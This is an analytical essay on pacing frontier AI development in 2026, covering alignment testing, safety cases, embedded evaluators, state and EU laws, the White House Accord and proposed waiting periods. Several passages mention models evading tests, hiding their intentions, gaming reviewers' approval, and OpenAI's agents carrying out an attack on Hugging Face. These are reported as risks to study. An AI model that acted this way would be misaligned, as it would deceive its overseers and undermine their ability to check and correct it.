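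People may also get worse at checking if they leave it to AI. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), better automated checking gives people less reason to maintain their own skill, even though a safety case may depend on that skill. Developers could measure it by planting errors in research and counting how many of them reviewers find. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human review provides only as much assurance as the evidence that it works, and that a careless reviewer can make an unchecked result look verified.

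*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research can mislead people even when no AI system is trying to deceive them. Capability researchers can measure whether a new model is better at programming, but alignment researchers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about more dangerous situations. People are often bad at such judgements. If a developer trains its agents to win reviewers' approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

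Combining evidence from several tests is difficult too. Suppose that each of six tests misses half of all dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent, of dangerous models pass all six. But if one dangerous model in ten has a trait that makes every test miss it, about 11 per cent pass. A developer that assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of about seven. More research by AI agents might not correct the mistake, since agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots.

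### Would a few more months be enough?

Bowman expects roughly today's methods to be enough for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. He thinks that half a dozen well-built and largely independent tests would catch any plausible dangerous model at that level, and that a developer would probably need only a few rounds of retraining. He argues that misaligned models so far have mostly resulted from understandable training mistakes, and that thorough testing could have found them.

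How reassuring a pass is depends on how often training goes wrong. If a share p of training attempts produces a dangerous model, and the tests miss a share m of those but never reject a safe one, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

| Attempts that produce a dangerous model | Average attempts until one passes, if tests miss 1% | Chance that the passing model is dangerous, if tests miss 1% | The same, if tests miss 10% |
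|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% | 91% |

If each round takes six weeks, a leader with six months can make four attempts. If its tests miss 1 per cent of faulty models, it has a 94 per cent chance of getting a model through when half of attempts go wrong, but only a 37 per cent chance when nine in ten do. Repeated failure is also a reason to doubt the model that finally passes, because it suggests that training usually goes wrong. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but Bowman worries that each round of retraining selects slightly for models that evade the tests. He thinks a developer might safely retrain and retest thousands of times if it had excellent versions of all the tests, but a handful of rounds could be too many if it had only two or three.

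Greenblatt and Larsen would use many of the same methods, but they are much less confident that a few months would be enough. Researchers might not complete enough rounds in time, or the tests might fail without anyone noticing. *AI 2040* allows what Rodriguez and Cox call "a cautious decade spent solving alignment".

Some supporters of an international halt think no lead a company could plausibly have would be enough. They tend to believe that AI capable of doing the hardest parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust with it. In that case, extra months with such a system would achieve little, and some would rather wait until people can enhance human intelligence. In the table, they expect to be near the bottom with poor tests, while Bowman expects to be nearer the top with good ones.

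The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter. Training clearly went wrong at OpenAI, and the company traced the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. But people noticed the known failures before they caused irreversible harm, which is roughly what Bowman would expect at this level of capability. He expects training methods and tests to become less reliable once models reason much better than people. He hopes early AGI will have sped up safety research by then, so his optimism also depends on AI doing research that people can trust.

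No published survey seems to cover how the chance of success changes with the amount of lead a developer spends. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026. Experts and people with strong forecasting records thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major disaster by 2050. The survey covered different scenarios for AI progress, but slower progress everywhere differs from a pause by one leader whose rivals keep going.

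### How to tell whether the research worked

Before pausing, a developer should write down which results would let it resume. After several months of watching rivals catch up, it will be tempted to decide that whatever it has achieved is enough.

It also needs a final test that nobody has used to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues hid one test from their agents, but then used it to pick which of the leading methods to examine further. A method could do well on that test partly by luck, so they relied on a separate audit for the last check. A developer that keeps retraining its model until it passes the final test needs a new test for the same reason.

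Bowman suggests a harsher check, in which researchers who know about all the tests try to build a dangerous model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests aren't good enough, but the developer learns less if they fail, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

Successful predictions would be more convincing than a list of passed tests. If researchers can correctly predict which change in training will make a model deceptive, they probably understand something about the cause. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI system to forecast the next model's failures from what researchers knew about earlier ones. Developers could try this system on past generations, whose failures they already know, before relying on it for a new model. Its forecasts would still be less reliable for a model that differed greatly from all the previous ones.

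### When to share the results

A leader that keeps its safety methods to itself does nothing to make its rivals' models safer. Bowman recommends that developers share repeatable lessons from each failure, so that others can avoid the same danger and governments can respond to it. The leader can do this before it has solved the whole problem. If a rival will reach a dangerous level of capability in three months and needs two months to adopt a method, the leader has one month to publish it.

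Rivals are more likely to adopt methods that cost them little. The training data that Sonnet 5 created for Opus 4.8 contained only about 2,400 examples, while some published methods use hundreds of thousands. Nobody has shown that the same data would work for another company's models, but trying it would be cheap.

A developer has reasons to hold some results back. If it publishes its exact test questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass without behaving any better. It can publish how it built the tests and give the questions only to trusted evaluators. Some safety research also makes models more capable. A method that makes AI better at hard conceptual research would help with alignment, but it could help a rival overtake the leader before the leader had finished its safety research. The leader might share such a method only with companies that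 had agreed to slow down, or keep it private until the pause was over.

*AI 2040* would leave much less to the leader's discretion. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's agreement between the United States and China would make developers publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their most advanced training data centres. Publication would speed up safety research and make dangerous practices easier to spot. It would also make it hard for any company to stay far ahead, but safety researchers would no longer need a company to have a large lead, because the agreement itself would give them time.

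## Arrangements that could enforce the investment

OpenAI apparently never gave its safety team most of the compute it had promised, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before having to honour it. Nobody outside either company had the power to stop them. Boards, auditors, contracts and laws could provide that power, but as of the end of November 2026, none of those in place made a leading developer slow down or do a minimum amount of safety research.

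### Arrangements inside one company

A developer can bind itself in several ways, though it usually keeps the power to undo them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | What outsiders can check | Does it require safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust with a safety mandate | Directors or trustees | Shareholders, and in practice staff and investors | Little beyond published reports | No |
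| Earmarked compute | The developer | The developer | Nothing, unless it opens its records | Yes |
| Safety case before training continues | Whoever judges the case, so far the developer | So far, nobody outside | The argument, if the developer publishes it | Only if known safeguards aren't enough |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | The developer, which chooses how to respond to them | The developer, by ending their access | Training, testing and security practices | No |

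A board's legal powers matter only if its decisions hold. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted a structure that lets a safety committee of the non-profit's board halt the release of a model. OpenAI could keep its technical lead during a halt, as it could during any delayed release.

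When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic meant this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but investors could also use it to weaken the trust if it got in their way.

Earmarking compute is the most direct way to make a developer do safety research. To avoid the fate of OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, a promise would need a share that grows with the company, a definition of safety research, and someone independent who can read the computing clusters' records. The definition is the hardest part, because training that makes a model more honest during long tasks is both alignment research and product development, and a company short of its target would be tempted to count all of it. An earmark also doesn't limit the speed of development.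 In Gan's racing model, the risk stays above one half even if every developer has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety.

### Safety cases as gates

A developer could also be required to show that a model is safe before going further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents kill people. For example, a developer might claim that its new model can't sabotage the training of its successor. It would break this claim into smaller ones, such as that the model can't tell when someone is checking its work, and support each with test results. A reviewer would then accept or reject the argument.

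*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers can use safety cases for decisions about internal use as well as releases. This matters for a leading developer because often nobody outside the company has seen its most capable model.

Whether such a gate leads to safety research depends on how high the standard is. If a developer can satisfy the reviewer with access restrictions and monitoring that it already has, it will probably stop there. If nobody yet knows how to show that the model is safe, the developer has to do research to find out before it can continue.

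It also depends on who the reviewer is. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI was therefore judging its own argument, and a company that is losing its lead while it waits isn't a neutral judge.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators, such as a team from METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check practices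 "at the level of nuts and bolts".

Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers at Anthropic have had this kind of access to new Claude models since mid-October. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July, or more than 900 for each evaluator.

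Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for a regulator that can act on what they find. METR's researchers can report a problem but can't stop a training run, and they stay only as long as Anthropic wants them there. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they inspect.

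Evaluators could show a rival that a leader's pause is real, though they don't make a developer do any safety research. If an evaluator confirmed that 100 engineers had moved from pretraining to alignment and were still there three months later, a rival would have better grounds for slowing down too than if the leader had only announced the move in a blog post.

### Changing what the winner gets

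A different approach is to make winning less valuable. The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would do this through a pledge to donate much of any enormous profits from AI. It would not require safety research or audits.

Bova and colleagues used Armstrong and colleagues' race model to study whether developers would sign. Suppose two developers decide whether to sign before they know who will lead, and learn each other's capabilities afterward. The maximum capability is 1, the enmity is 0.5, and winning without a disaster is worth 1. If the developers consider the donations one-fifth as bad as a disaster, the formulas in Bova and colleagues' paper give the results below.

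| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0.44 |
| Half | 25% | 0.58 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

The developers gain by promising to give away some of their money because the promise makes them more likely to survive and enjoy the rest, or at least to see it spent on something they value. The benefit is largest when the race is most dangerous.

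Once a leader knows its position, it may no longer benefit from signing. In a close race, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, the half pledge still raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.65. But a leader far enough ahead to take complete precautions anyway would expect a payoff of 1 without the clause and 0.9 with it, so it has no selfish reason to sign, although in that case the clause would add nothing to safety.

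Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that developers don't wait for each other. Enforcement is the harder problem. Auditors can check profits more easily than research, and courts can enforce a contract, but O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with extremely powerful AI, the kind of company the clause was written for, might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

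Governments could also pay for safety research. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor could make disaster very unlikely, and that it was often best to subsidise the most productive one. But subsidising a competitor only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often made disaster more likely. Making compute cheaper also subsidises capability research, so a government that wants safety research has to pay for it separately and check what it gets, which again raises the problem of defining safety research.

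### Laws in Europe and three American states

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The National Law Review reported that amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

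California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers had to register from November 2026. Illinois has also enacted SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills and reports that Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough.

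These laws make it harder for a developer to hide a broken promise, because they require it to write down its plan. The developer still chooses most of what the plan contains. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for the California law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that companies will submit one plan to the state and follow a different one. He also doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

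OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, applies to models deployed to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A leading developer could therefore use an unreleased model to speed up its capability research for months, with less scrutiny than a released model would receive.

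Five state legislators who sponsored the three American laws seem to agree that their laws don't solve the problem of speed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked developers in September to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification. The legislators did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

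### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of controls in the one-page document:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
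- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, and the signatories will set the standards themselves at regular meetings. They also don't have to publish the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

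A company could meet all of these commitments by applying the safeguards it already has and having somebody check them. It would not have to do any new safety research or slow its development. Gan therefore expects the accord to have a limited effect even if the audits work well. If good audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the three developers in the model respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the risk at 66 per cent.

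As critics object, the accord in its current form does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Writing its four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but still wouldn't limit speed. It would, however, make the audits harder to abandon, and auditors would gain the knowledge of the companies that a government would need if it later wanted to limit speed.

### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project has proposed a regime that would use safety cases to enforce a legal limit on risk. As Gan describes it, third-party assessors would estimate the risk from each company's development, and the government would cap that risk. A company at its cap would have to slow down or make its models safer. Good safety research would then have commercial value, because the company that did it could continue development while its rivals waited.

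In a worked example with three companies, the AI Futures Project judged that this regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. That is a 63 per cent fall in cumulative hazard, from 1.39 to 0.51. If the companies contribute equally to that hazard, each one's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from about 37 to 16 per cent.

The 40 per cent is the AI Futures Project's judgement and was not derived from data. Earlier calculations depend on it, because Gan used it to set the productivity of safety research in the models behind them. Gan treated the regime as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research and worked out how fast safety knowledge must grow for such a pause to leave a 40 per cent risk. If the AI Futures Project had guessed more than about 49 per cent, Gan's model of the race could not have reproduced developers spending half of their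 compute on capability research.

Even if the guess is right, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe is terrible. The regime would also need assessors who can quantify the danger from a model that may be hiding its intentions, and there is no accepted method for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. OpenAI had specified preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, much more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the assessors. If Congress enacted preemption first, state laws would disappear before anything could replace them.

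### A limit on speed

Amodei's November essay suggested five elements for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes them as follows:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model can help to develop its successors
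- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

The waiting period directly slows development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work, so safety researchers can use the new model during the wait and capability researchers can't. This moves some AI labour towards safety research without a quota.

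How much time a waiting period adds depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose that capability research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, researchers do w days' worth of work with the old model, which would have taken only w/s days with the new one. As long as the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, the delay per generation is

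w × (1 − 1/s).

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows a developer only a little while AI adds little to research, and by nearly the full waiting period once AI does most of the research. It is fairly easy to verify, since an inspector only has to find out which model the capability researchers used on which day. But a developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps and claiming that none of them advances the frontier. A law that applied only to models better than any rival's would also hold back the leader while followers caught up.

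Slowing down does not by itself oblige a company to use the extra time well. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment. Evaluators inside the companies would help outsiders see whether the time was spent that way. The safety thresholds, if demanding enough, could make the research necessary.

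Some legislators do not want to depend on that research succeeding. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would remove much of the incentive for developers to race, but regulators would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before such a system existed.

### Whether rules protect incumbents

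Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan lets the leading companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out. He argues that only they can afford large legal teams, and that nobody has said how to keep the officials in charge of the limits honest.

The California and New York laws try to avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But according to Lawfare, startups dispute that the exemption spares them the burden. A small company that builds on a large developer's model, for instance, may have to answer many of the same questions from its customers.

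The objection is stronger against audits than against speed limits. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs Google, while a waiting period mostly affects whoever has the best models. The objection is strongest against the accord, because its signatories set their own standards. OpenAI's behaviour also gives critics some reason for suspicion. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

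Amodei's proposals are harder to explain as protection for Anthropic. He opposes broad preemption, wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with that law. Still, a rule that keeps new competitors out might reduce the danger, because in Gan's model each additional developer makes the race faster. That defence of the rules would be uncomfortable, since it accepts that very few companies control a very powerful technology.

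No federal law had settled these questions by the end of November. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of the most capable models. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill the core of a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Punto Informatico thinks the new Democratic majority improves the prospects for a law, but Trump could veto it.

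### What a joint slowdown needs

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the option to slow down to exist before they need it, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they aren't asking anyone to slow down now.

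OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz cites one count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Employees of xAI were notably absent. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours a halt, thought the letter understated the danger and made it sound manageable with better security measures.

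One of the missing tools is a way to verify how companies use their compute. The same chips can serve customers, train a better model or test an old one for deception. An inspector who counts chips and measures their electricity use learns how much computing a company does, but not what it is for. To enforce a limit on capability research, the inspector would need to see the code and know enough to recognise a capability experiment labelled as safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

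Companies would also have to disclose what their unreleased models can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder it is to sustain restraint. Musk, responding to Amodei, thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. A pause in releases would look like restraint to the public while every company continued to race in private. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, called for more openness about training runs, internal use and the pace of progress.

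Finally, companies need legal permission, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A promise by OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like a conspiracy to give customers worse products. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. According to Gan, the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, which leaves room for common safety standards. An agreement on how fast to develop models is riskier. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

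Congress could grant an antitrust exemption that covers agreements on safety and pace but not on prices. Gan thinks that distinction makes sense but doesn't claim the exemption would be harmless, because companies that meet to discuss pace may also make other agreements. A cap on risk or a compulsory waiting period set by the government wouldn't require companies to agree with each other. That is one advantage over the framework that Bores and colleagues requested, since state legislators can't waive federal antitrust law by asking companies to cooperate.

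### Whether rivals abroad would stop

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

The risk that Chinese developers will catch up is a strong objection to a long American halt but a weaker one to a limited delay. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research and a company builds two a year. A 90-day wait would then set the company back 45 days per model, or about three months a year. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they could close a six-month gap in two years. American companies could accept that for a while, especially if better security also slowed the flow of their methods to China, but not indefinitely.

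Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke the competition that Bessent fears. They also point out that a country can win the race and still lose control of its own AI. Bessent assumes that the winner would be able to use what it had built.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's *AI 2040* scenario has an international agreement come first. Domestic rules would let inspectors practise on companies that have to cooperate. Inspectors would need the same skills under an agreement with China, where conditions would be much harder. The openness that *AI 2040* calls for, which according to Axios covers everything except model weights, would make their work easier.

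Amodei wants both to slow China down and to make a deal with it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, his policy is for the United States to restrict chip exports, crack down on distillation and improve security, while seeking an agreement that bans certain dangerous uses, requires tests before release and limits how fast AI can improve itself. These aims may conflict. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". China has little reason to accept limits on the speed of AI progress from a country that means to hold it back regardless, although it might accept them in exchange for more chips.

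Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay, but later in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help both governments respond to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. The two governments announced no limit on how fast their companies could develop AI.
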